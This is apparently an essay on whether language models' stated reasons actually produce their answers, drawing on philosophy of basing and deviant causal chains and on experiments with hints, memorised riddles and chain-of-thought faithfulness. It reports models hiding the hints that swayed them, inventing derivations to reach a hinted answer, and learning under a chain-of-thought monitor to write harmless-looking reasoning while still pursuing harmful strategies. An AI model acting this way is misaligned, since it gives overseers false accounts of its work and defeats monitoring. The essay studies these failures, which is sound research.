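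Korcz combined the causal and doxastic accounts. On his view, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it through the person's own reasons, beliefs and inferences. It also rests on a reason if the person judges that the reason is good, as long as both the reason and the belief helped to cause that judgement. This excludes Ezekiel, whose judgement came from his leader. Critics complain that Korcz has merely joined two unrelated conditions with an "or". He answers that people can take account of a reason either by responding to it or by reflecting on it, so a theory should cover both.

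Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further approaches. On the first, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. The second appeals to the reasons people would give if asked to defend their beliefs. Applied to models, the second approach would make nearly every stated reason the basis of the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 95 would rest on carrying the 1, although researchers found no carrying in the computation they traced. The approach has trouble with people too, since a juror unaware of her own prejudice might sincerely cite the evidence for a belief that came from the prejudice.

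### The nervous climber

Even if causation is necessary for basing, it is not enough. In 1973 Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He has a reason to let go, and having that reason causes him to let go, but he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

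A causal path of this sort is a *deviant causal chain*. It leads from a consideration to an act or belief without making the consideration the person's reason. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* contrasts the climber with a gunman whose shot kills his enemy only by waking a herd of wild pigs, which trample her. The gunman shot intentionally and the chain became deviant afterward, whereas the climber's chain is deviant before he has done anything intentional.

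In an example from Alvin Plantinga, you suddenly see Sylvia, and your belief that you see her rattles you so much that you drop a cup of tea and scald your leg. You then believe that your leg hurts. Your belief about Sylvia helped cause your belief about your leg, but the second belief is not based on the first.

This case differs from the climber's, because seeing Sylvia is no reason to think that your leg hurts, whereas the climber's want and belief were a reason to let go. A closer parallel is a chess player who notices that her queen is trapped, which is good evidence that she will lose. She panics, and because she always expects the worst when she panics, she comes to believe that she will lose. She never considers what a trapped queen means for the game, and a loud bang would have had the same effect on her. The trapped queen is a good reason for her belief and also causes it, but she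 doesn't hold the belief for that reason.

### What is the right way to cause a belief?

Davidson said that the cause must work "in the right way" and thought it hopeless to spell out what that way is. Keil defends him on this in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, but others have tried to say what the right way is.

McCain requires the reason to be a *direct* cause. Roughly, this means that if we changed only the reason and held all the other relevant events fixed, the belief would change. In Plantinga's case, the belief rests on the pain, which is its direct cause, and not on the sight of Sylvia. However, this rule also excludes the early steps of an ordinary argument. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and then infers another from that, her final belief does not rest on her original evidence on McCain's account. He replies that the belief still depends on that evidence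 without resting on it. Similarly, only the last steps of a long chain of thought could be reasons for the answer.

Even when one belief directly causes another, it may not be the reason for it. Turri imagines a man called Wilt who believes that his lettuce has wilted. Because of a random fault in his brain, this belief immediately makes him believe that the Patriots, an American football team, will win twelve games this season. Nothing mental comes between the two beliefs, but the lettuce is not his reason for the prediction.

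Christopher Peacocke proposed that the response must be sensitive to the *content* of the reason, so that a different content would have produced a correspondingly different response. When you reach for a cup, your hand would have gone further to the left if you had wanted it to. The climber's nerves do not work like this, since many other frightening thoughts would have loosened his grip just as well. But suppose that his alarm grows with the amount of rope he thinks of letting out, so that the thought of letting out a few centimetres makes his hand slip a little and the thought of a metre makes it slip a lot. His hand's movement now matches the content of his thought, even though he is still only trembling.

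McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, makes a related proposal, using Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause must be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that its description should contain exactly as much detail as the effect required. For example, if a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the proportional cause is that the triangle is red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too general, since it would not have pecked at a blue one. McDonnell argues that the thought of wilfully harming someone unnerved the climber, and that the details about ropes and grip made no difference. The specific thought that would have given him a reason to loosen his hold was therefore not the proportional cause of his loosening it.

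Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, answers that the details could easily have mattered. The climber might once have had an accident on this same rock face, with the same partner and equipment, so that the specific thought of loosening his hold here, with this man on the rope, now unnerves him. The cause is then proportional, but the case is still deviant.

Proportionality also seems to exclude too much. McDonnell himself points out that we say hemlock killed Socrates, although many other poisons would have done so. Similarly, a careful doctor who refuses a patient ibuprofen because of an ulcer would also have refused if the patient had instead been taking a blood thinner. The proportional cause of her refusal is the raised risk of bleeding. Applied strictly, the rule would stop us from saying that she refused because of the ulcer, even though that is a good explanation.

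Kieran Setiya suggested that a desire must keep guiding an action after starting it, which rules out a sudden loss of grip. But Browne imagines a climber who dwells on the thought of letting go, begins to tremble, and gradually loses his hold. The thought acts on him throughout, but he still does not let go for the reason it gives him.

Harry Frankfurt had a more demanding idea of guidance, which Di Nucci prefers to causal accounts. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but he is guiding the car as long as he is ready and able to correct it. The trembling climber cannot correct his grip, so he is not guiding it. Frankfurt's account handles the climber well because it explains that he lacks control. But it doesn't identify the driver's reason. One driver might coast to save fuel and another because he enjoys the quiet, and both could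 be in full control. The account is also difficult to apply to belief. The nearest equivalent is a readiness to revise the belief if the reason no longer holds, which is the dispositional account that Bondy describes.

Another approach distinguishes what *manifests* a disposition from what merely happens because of it. If a glass falls and breaks, the breaking manifests its fragility. If someone catches a falling glass because they know it is fragile, the glass stays whole partly because of its fragility, but its staying whole does not manifest fragility. In *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013), John Hyman argues that both sides of the debate over action had misunderstood dispositions, and he treats deviance as a case of this distinction. He describes a man who takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes, and is knocked unconscious by the crash. The drug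 caused him to lose consciousness, but not in the way a sleeping drug is supposed to. For Hyman, a desire is also a disposition, and an action done because of the desire manifests it.

Turri applies the idea to belief. On his account, a reason is yours if the causal relation between it and your belief manifests one of your *cognitive traits*, which are dispositions or habits to form or sustain beliefs in certain circumstances. Examples are trusting what other people say and drawing a conclusion from an "if... then" statement. Seeing Sylvia causes you to believe that your leg hurts, but you have no habit of treating her presence as evidence of pain. Some links in the chain, such as the one from the pain to the belief, do manifest a cognitive trait, but Turri requires the whole causal relation between reason and belief to manifest one.

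Turri counts fallacious habits of reasoning as cognitive traits, and he has to, because people often believe things for bad reasons. But this makes it hard to exclude a deviant chain that recurs. Suppose the fault in Wilt's brain becomes permanent, so that every wilted lettuce makes him more confident in the Patriots. He now has a stable disposition to form a belief in certain circumstances. Turri says that if we add a disposition to trust the strange connection to cases like Plantinga's, it becomes plausible that the belief rests on the strange reason. That is reasonable if Wilt has come to treat lettuce as a sign of how the team will do, but much less plausible if the same fault simply keeps recurring. We could require that Wilt be disposed to treat the lettuce *as evidence*, but then the account relies on something very close to what it was supposed to explain. Browne raises the same kind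 of objection to accounts of action. He argues that they can't sort the cases without mentioning what is a reason for what, and that mentioning it makes them circular.

Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, raises several objections to Hyman. Even if desires are dispositions, it doesn't follow that beliefs are, and people also act on beliefs. A very stingy man may also give a beggar £50 one day, and attributing this to a generous disposition that lasted two minutes explains nothing. Schroeder's broadest objection is that we usually cannot tell how our desires cause our actions. He bought a bicycle and says he did so to go on weekend tours, but he may also have wanted to support the local shop or look sporty to the neighbours, and he can't observe which of these desires caused the purchase. He argues that if a person's reason were whatever caused the action in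 the right way, we could hardly ever apply the concept.

This is a strong objection to causal accounts of what people ordinarily mean by "my reason", but it has less force for models. Developers can run a model again on many slightly different records, so a claim about its dispositions need not rest on one occasion. Researchers can also inspect some of its causal paths, as when they found features for pre-eclampsia active in Haiku before it answered. And we have less reason to trust a model's account of its own reasons than a person's, since Haiku misdescribed how it did addition.

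Ye combines a causal condition with a doxastic one. On her account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief *because* the person believes that the reason supports it. This excludes Wilt, who doesn't think his lettuce has any bearing on football. Like the doxastic accounts, it has difficulty with young children. It also relies on two causal links, one from the reason to the belief and one from the judgement of support to that first link. Either could presumably go wrong in the way the climber's did.

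### Does the "no" rest on the ulcer?

None of these repairs yields a definition that covers every case. But the model in the ibuprofen example gives a sound reason, so we don't need an account that also covers coin tosses and lettuces. We can ask the narrower, easier question of whether the model responded to the ulcer because the ulcer raises the risk of bleeding, which is what makes it a reason.

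One way to test whether an answer rests on a stated reason is to delete the fact that the model cites and see whether the answer changes. A stated reason can pass this test without being the reason for the answer. The KEYWORD version, which reacts only to the word "ulcer", passes because deleting the ulcer from the record removes the word and changes the answer to "yes", even though the risk of bleeding played no part in its original answer.

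The chain is deviant because it goes from the word "ulcer" to "no" without an estimate of the bleeding risk. The REASONING version also starts from the word, since a language model gets its information about the patient from text, but it reaches its "no" through such an estimate.

Browne gives a closely matching example about people. Your friend comes to a crossroads, sees a sign that points left, and turns left. A stranger who has never seen a signpost looks at the same sign, and something about it makes him decide to turn left too. We can say that both turned left because the sign pointed that way, but only your friend followed the sign, even if she did so without thinking. The KEYWORD version resembles the stranger.

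The accounts of basing disagree about whether the "no" rests on the ulcer in these versions. The table shows what each account implies if we treat the model's explanation as a judgement that the ulcer supports the answer.

| Account | REASONING | FIXED-ANSWER | KEYWORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with no further condition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dispositional (the answer would change without the ulcer) | Yes | No | Yes |
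| Doxastic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Korcz's mixed account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal, because of a judgement of support | Yes | No | No |
| Manifestation of a response to bleeding risk | Yes | No | No |

The FIXED-ANSWER version, which refuses every medicine and then searches the record for a justification, seems to meet Korcz's conditions for an answer that rests on the ulcer. Its judgement that the ulcer is a good reason comes partly from the ulcer and partly from the "no" it has already given, and Korcz seems to require nothing more. Because his account applies at a particular time, he could say that the answer came to rest on the ulcer only once the model had explained itself. But even then the answer doesn't depend on the explanation, since the model would have kept to its "no" if it had found nothing in the record. The lawyer is in the same situation, so anyone who sides with Lehrer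 about the lawyer will find it hard to say what is wrong with the FIXED-ANSWER version, which seems a good reason to side with Goldman.

A more difficult case lies between the REASONING and KEYWORD versions. A new receptionist with no medical training has a card that reads "Past ulcer: no ibuprofen". She reads each record properly, so "no history of ulcer" does not mislead her. When she says "no" to this patient, the past ulcer is part of her reason, because she took account of it as a fact about the patient. Suppose she adds that ibuprofen would raise the risk of another bleed, which she once read on a poster and has not thought about since. That part of her explanation is not her reason. The model's reply also mentions both the ulcer and its effect on the risk, and an answer can rest on the first without resting on the second.

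The MEMORISED version is difficult in a different way. The bleeding risk is presumably a remote cause of the model's answer, but only because whoever wrote the exam item took it into account. This is closer to trusting another person's word than to the case of the tigers, since people who have forgotten how they learned about tigers did once have a reason of their own. If the model's answer rests on any reason, it is that the exam gave that answer, and the model's explanation does not mention the exam.

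People might be in a similar position without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Schaffer's sceptical argument about a "debasing demon". Unlike Descartes's demon, which makes our beliefs false, Schaffer's leaves our beliefs true and our reasons adequate, but makes each belief rest on something that does not justify it. It may also deceive us about which reason each belief rests on.

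### Answers that would have been the same anyway

An effect *counterfactually depends* on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. The KEYWORD version shows that an answer can depend on a fact in this way without resting on it. An answer can also rest on a fact without counterfactually depending on it.

The same problem arises in simpler cases of causation. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) describes Suzy, who breaks a bottle by throwing a rock at it, with no backup thrower waiting. If there had been one, the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but her rock would still have been the one that broke it. In Turri's baseball game, the Red Sox would likewise have won without Schilling, but Schilling still won the game.

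Suppose we give the REASONING version a backup. If it finds no clear risk in the record, it refuses anyway, to be safe. For the patient with the ulcer, the backup isn't used, because the estimated bleeding risk already produces the "no". If we delete the ulcer, the backup produces the "no" instead. We would conclude from the deletion test that the ulcer made no difference. That conclusion is correct for the FIXED-ANSWER version but wrong here, because the original answer did rest on the ulcer.

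When several reasons jointly support a decision, testing them one at a time can also miss them all. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which proposes a definition of intention for AI systems. In their example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose the gift costs her 5 units of satisfaction and each benefit is worth 4. Giving leaves her 7 units better off, but she wouldn't give for any one benefit alone. If she could keep her money and still get one of the benefits, keeping it would be worth 4, so she would still give. A test of one benefit at a time would therefore find that none of them matters. If she could keep her money and still get two, keeping it would be worth 8, so she wouldn't give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest *sets* of outcomes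 that would change the decision. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not.

If we switch off the model's backup and then delete the ulcer, the answer changes, but this doesn't prove that the ulcer was the reason, because a model whose parts work in a different order can give the same result. McCain uses a similar test when he sets aside redundant causes before asking what a change in the reason would do. Imagine a model that always refuses first, and that can reason about bleeding risk but does so only when the refusal is switched off. With the refusal on, it answers "no" whether or not the record mentions an ulcer. With the refusal off, it answers "no" for the patient with the ulcer and "yes" for the patient without one. The REASONING version with a backup gives the same four answers, but in normal use it answers because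 of the ulcer, while the model that refuses first has an ability it did not use, like Martinez in the clubhouse.

The two models differ in which process ran. In one, the estimate of bleeding risk rose and produced the "no", while the other had no such estimate. So an unused reason is better understood as one that played no part in producing the answer than as one whose removal would leave the answer unchanged.

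## How models come to give sound reasons that did not produce their answers

A language model can give a good reason that did not produce its answer. It learns both to answer questions and to explain answers, but ordinary training does little to make the explanation depend on whatever produced the answer. This can happen without any motive, whereas people who give such reasons often have one, such as hiding a prejudice.

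### Learning to answer and learning to explain

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on questions with known answers, using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and the training makes successful ones more likely. If success means a correct final answer, every route to that answer earns the same reward. Suppose a thousand of the practice questions ask whether a patient with an ulcer can take ibuprofen, and the right answer is always "no". The REASONING version, which estimates the risk of bleeding, and the KEYWORD version, which reacts to the word "ulcer", score equally well on these questions. Only records such as "no history of ulcer" favour the REASONING version, and there may be few of them. The model can also memorise an answer if it appears with its question many times in the data.

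The model also learns to explain answers from its training data. Textbooks, worked exam answers and medical advice put good reasons next to right answers, so the model learns which reasons go with which answers. It can then supply reasons for an answer to a question, wherever the answer came from. A model that has already settled on "no" can find the ulcer in the record and write a sentence about bleeding that is just as good as if the bleeding risk had led to the "no".

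Writing the reasons before the answer does not remove the problem. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, write down what a model learns to maximise when it trains on worked examples:

log p(steps | question) + log p(answer | steps, question)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the text in the example, and the bar means "given". The first term grows as the model gets better at writing steps that suit the question. The second grows as it gets better at answering given both the question and the steps. But neither term depends on whether the model works out the answer from the steps or gets it from the question alone.

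In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained three small Qwen models on questions that come with reference texts, rewarding only the answers. Two larger models judged how many of the written steps the texts supported. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the score on questions that combine facts from several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while the share of supported steps fell from about 68% to about 64%. The steps also got slightly worse in the 8-billion-parameter model but slightly better in the 4-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that answers can improve without the steps improving. When the researchers also rewarded supported steps, both the answers and the steps improved at every size.

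That second reward still doesn't depend on whether the model used its steps, and rewarding the text of an explanation can do harm. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which the reward took account of a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Tanneru and colleagues, whom they also cite, had only partial success in training models to give faithful explanations by penalising inconsistencies. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused their answers.

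Another cause is that a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, does many things at once, whereas a chain of thought is a single sequence of text. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model asked to divide 24 by 3 may recall the result as a fact, recognise 24 from the 8 times table and carry out the division, all in parallel. The explanation then describes at most one of these processes, or gives a school method that matches none of them, as with Haiku's sum.

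Parallel routes also make it hard to tell which one produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues take this to show that the step had little effect. The step may have had no effect, or another route may have taken over once it was gone, like the backup in the REASONING version. Barez and colleagues add that much of the evidence on parallel routes comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B.

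### A disguised answer and a sound derivation

The experiment closest to the ibuprofen case is in *Correct but Incomplete*, by Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie. They gave 450 questions to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions were divided equally between multiple-choice science, arithmetic word problems and yes/no questions of fact. Each model answered every question twice, writing out its reasoning before its answer. The two prompts differed only in that one included the correct answer, disguised as the user's guess.

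The guess raised the accuracy of every model on every set of questions, by about 3 to 58 percentage points. For each model, the researchers sampled 30 cases in which it had been wrong without the guess and right with it. The first author read all 180 explanations and checked whether each mentioned the guess. If it didn't, he judged whether the steps were consistent and sufficient to reach the answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Richards and colleagues give.

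| Model | Explanations that omit the guess (of 30) | Logically sound explanations among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 | 14 |
| OLMo 7B | 30 | 11 |
| Mistral 8B | 29 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA 8B | 29 | 17 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 27 | 15 |

Of the 180 explanations, 173 left out the guess. About half of those, 87, gave a sound reason for a right answer.

It is less clear whether the stated reason produced the answer. Richards and colleagues describe these explanations as valid reasoning that did not produce the answer, but they only varied the guess. This shows that the guess made a difference, but not whether the derivations did too. A pupil might need to look up the answer at the back of the book, then find a correct solution that convinces her, and so rely on both. Another might copy the answer and add a solution for show. Their written work may be identical,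 and the models could have resembled either of them. The 87 explanations are certainly incomplete, as the title claims, but some of the derivations may have helped produce the answers.

Without the user's guess, all six models got fewer than half of the yes/no questions right, and OLMo got only 10%, although random answers would be right about 50% of the time. This suggests that many answers were marked wrong because the scoring did not accept their form. If so, the guess may have helped partly by showing the model what an answer should look like, and a change from wrong to right would not always mean that the model had taken its answer from the user. This doubt doesn't affect the arithmetic problems, where a model can't score below chance in the same way, but the gains there were mostly smaller.

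Richards and colleagues claim only that sound but incomplete explanations occur in several models and subjects. They do not estimate how common these are on ordinary questions, where researchers have not planted the decisive evidence and so do not know what to look for.

### When models admit a hint

Richards and colleagues adapted an established method, the hint experiment. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue, keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue favours, and count how often the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much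 as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the position and gave reasons for whichever option they had chosen.

Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into exam questions. When a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's computation as it rationalised a hint. They gave it a trigonometry problem and told it that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and claimed that a certain cosine was 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to the hinted answer. The explanation therefore helped produce the model's final answer, but the hinted answer had already determined the explanation. A careful reader could have caught this because the arithmetic was invented. If the hint had been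 correct and a valid derivation had been available, the same backward process might have produced one of Richards's sound explanations.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the hint experiments to 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, such as a fake answer key attached to the question or a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the option suggested by one of the five hints that consisted of text. According to a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint most often when it was presented as coming from unauthorised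 access to the answer key (79.4%) and least often when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition, and possibly because the model had been updated. A second way of classifying the same runs gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 94.8%.

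What an overseer can learn also depends on which text they read. When Young searched for telltale keywords such as "professor", about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained them, but only about 28.6% of the final replies did. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final reply is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, users who see only the reply don't learn about the hint.

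All of Young's hints were misleading, so these experiments show that something outside the stated reason influenced the answer only in cases where the answer was wrong and the stated reason therefore unsound. Models may acknowledge correct hints less often. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This fits the result of Richards and colleagues, where only 7 of 180 explanations mentioned a correct guess. Perhaps the chain of thought has to resolve the conflict between a misleading hint and the model's own working, whereas a correct hint agrees with that working and needs no comment. If so, experiments with misleading hints make models look more open than they are about what led them to correct answers.

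But a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have reached its answer by sound reasoning. Barez and colleagues note that Zaman and Srivastava warn that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a model might consider a hint, confirm it by valid reasoning and then give only the reasoning. Most people would do the same after checking someone else's guess at a sum.

### Recalled riddles

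Experimenters plant hints, but a model's memory can influence it without outside help. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of questions in *The Riddle Riddle*. One riddle is about a cowboy who arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick.

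They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 adults solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that was not there.

A correct answer to a genuine riddle usually comes with a sound reason, since saying that Friday is the horse both answers the riddle and explains it. To test whether the answers came from memory, Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, but this may be because more capable models are better at both. Across riddles, the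 better the models remembered one, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered twin. General ability should have helped with both versions, so the familiar wording most likely triggered the stored solution, which was right for the original and wrong for the twin.

This is close to the MEMORISED version of the ibuprofen model, whose answer to a changed record also depended on whether the wording still triggered recall. But that model recalled only a "no" and then added an explanation, whereas riddle websites usually print the explanation with the answer, so a model can recall both together. It then neither invents the reason to fit the answer nor works out the answer from the reason. Similarly, we wouldn't credit people with solving a riddle they had heard before.

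The evidence is statistical, so it can't show which individual answers came from memory. A model may well have solved some riddles it had also memorized. Some of the altered riddles are also strange questions. One asks what lives when fed and thrives when given water, which has many possible answers. But Fascendini and colleagues accepted any answer that resolved the problem logically, and people did well on the altered set, so the strangeness of the questions probably explains only a small part of the models' difficulty.

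### Explanations that people labelled

Pham and colleagues built their benchmark from chains of thought that ten models wrote about questions with reference texts. Trained annotators marked whether the texts supported each step. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. This rate may not hold in general, because Pham and colleagues selected the 437 chains in the test set for being hard to judge, based on disagreement among other models.

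The figure also measures something different from deviant routes. A step can lack support in the reference texts and still be part of how the model reached its answer. In an example from Pham and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The texts connect him with the club IF Brommapojkarna, and the model wrote that this club is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, which is true but isn't in the texts. It then correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport.

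The annotators marked the step about Bromma as unsupported, and the model had broken its instruction to use only the texts. But it openly stated what it had recalled, and that fact may well have led it to Stockholm. In that case the stated reason was true and produced the answer, so the route wasn't deviant. The last step looks more doubtful, because it cites two of the reference texts for the claim that the club is based in Stockholm. One of them does suggest this by calling another club a "Stockholm rival", but the model had just settled on Stockholm from memory. The annotators marked this step as supported, which was correct by their criterion, but the citation may not show where the model got the information.

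Their second example differs in that the model corrects its own mistake. A passage states the principle that a seller commits fraud by knowingly passing off a defective item as sound, and applies it to a man who knew very little about the condition of the bicycle he sold. Qwen3-8B first accepts that he committed fraud, then points out that he did not know about the defect, and chooses the right criticism of the argument. The written correction appears to have led to the answer, so neither luck nor a hidden route is needed to explain why the answer was right. The 49.5% therefore includes open recall and ordinary self-correction, as well as any cases in which the written steps did not affect the answer.

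In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to label whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. They divide unfaithful chains of thought into two main types. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model constructs steps to justify an answer it already has. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Two experts labelled over 1,000 chains from four models and classed 41.66% of the unfaithful ones as post-hoc reasoning and 57.71% as spurious reasoning chains. They also recorded eight more specific signs, most commonly skipped steps (24.36%) and explanations that present the evidence selectively (19.74%).

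The experts judged the explanations unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers in the collection (about 23%). Shen and colleagues blame training that mainly optimises for correct answers. On one set of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than LLaMA 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but gave unfaithful explanations slightly more often (26% against 22%). This fits their diagnosis, but a gap of four points between two models is weak support for it.

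The FIXED-ANSWER version reasons post hoc. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, so their experts relied on visible signs in the text. They could detect a post-hoc explanation if it skipped a step or treated the evidence one-sidedly, but they would have had no reason to mark the sentence about the ulcer and the bleeding risk. The 185 cases are those in which the text showed such signs, and an unknown number of the other 605 correct answers may also have come from a deviant route.

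### Right answers before right steps

Pengmei and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an invented world of 1,000 entities and tracked when right answers and right steps appeared. A typical question is which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is the tallest, and the worked examples list the three heights before giving the name. The networks were trained on individual facts about every entity, but on worked examples for only 90% of them. The test questions were about the remaining 10%, so the networks couldn't have memorised the answers.

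At first, the networks got almost nothing right. Then their answers improved sooner than their complete solutions, so many correct answers came after wrong or missing steps. Later the gap closed. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the networks found a shortcut to the answer before they followed the steps they had been taught.

Guessing may explain part of the gap, since a network that has only learned to pick one of the three names is right a third of the time. But guessing alone doesn't explain why the gap grew larger and took longer to close as the number of names increased, because a guess succeeds less often when there are more names.

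During the gap, the answers were right but the stated steps were visibly wrong, in contrast to the ibuprofen case. A network can therefore learn to reach an answer before it learns to give the reasons for it. The steps later became correct, but this did not prove that the answers had begun to depend on them. Pengmei and colleagues disturbed the networks' internal states to find out which parts of the text mattered for the answer. In the comparison and sorting tasks, they found no clear link between particular parts of the text and the answer once the networks wrote out steps.

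How much the answer depended on the written steps varied widely between two other tasks. In one, the network had to follow a chain of facts, for instance from Alice to her employer and then to the city of its headquarters. Networks that gave only an answer got none of the new questions right, while those that wrote out the steps got all of them right, so their answers must have depended on the steps. In the other task, the network had to find the one entity that met two conditions. It listed the right candidates 93% of the time but named the right entity only 1% of the time, so it had learned to write correct steps without learning to use them.

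### How far the results carry over

All but one of these studies mainly tested small, older or openly available models, so it matters whether the results depend on size. In Pham and colleagues' tests, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 43.7% unsupported steps, compared with 23.8% for those with 27 to 35 billion. But in Young's hint experiments, size explained only about 7% of the differences in how often models acknowledged a hint. QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% of influential hints, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which is the same size, acknowledged 81%.

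Training seems to matter more there. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to produce long chains of thought, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. The later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did better than R1 in Young's test. Newer models may therefore mention misleading hints more often than the experiments of 2023 and 2025 suggest. It is unknown whether they also mention helpful hints more often than older models did, which is the case that matters for correct answers with sound reasons.

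Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is more likely to affect the answer when the problem is hard, because the model then needs the written steps to reach it. The task with the chain of facts fits this well. As models improve, a newer model may be able to answer at once a problem that an older model could solve only by writing out the steps. The newer model may still write those steps, but they may have no effect on its answer. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models give fewer reasons that played no part in their answers.

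Pham and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading commercial models from 2026, only to detect unsupported steps in other models' reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues had nine models, including these two and Claude Opus 4.6, answer questions themselves. All nine did worse on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest. Every model ran without extended reasoning, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering and might notice that the cowboy's dates add up. So recalled solutions still influenced leading models in early 2026, at least when they answered without it. Companies have released stronger models since. None of these studies planted a correct answer in a leading model's prompt to see whether it would give a sound derivation without mentioning the hint, as the small models did in the experiment by Richards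 and colleagues.

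## Whether these answers are right by luck

A model that gives a right answer and a good reason it did not use looks a lot like Gettier's Smith, who had good evidence for his either-or statement but was right only because Brown happened to be in Barcelona. If *p* is the model's answer, the argument from analogy goes like this:

1. The model believes *p*, or at least asserts it.
2. *p* is true.
3. The model has a sound justification for *p*.
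4. Given the model's route to *p*, it is an accident that *p* is true.
5. So the model does not know *p*.

In the ibuprofen example, *p* is the claim that ibuprofen is unsuitable for this patient, and we can assume it is true. The premises about belief, justification and accident are all open to dispute, and they are all true at once in fewer cases than we would expect from the analogy.

### Does the model believe its answer?

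On a functional reading, a system believes something if it has a state that functions as a belief, for example by guiding many different responses consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In one part, they gave models data on 500 patients from an American health survey and asked 16 questions about whether each patient had chronic kidney disease or needed a test for it. Some questions required a probability. Others required a decision, specified how bad a missed case would be, or involved a bet.

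They then tried to predict all 16 responses from a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For yes/no decisions, the formula is

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z)

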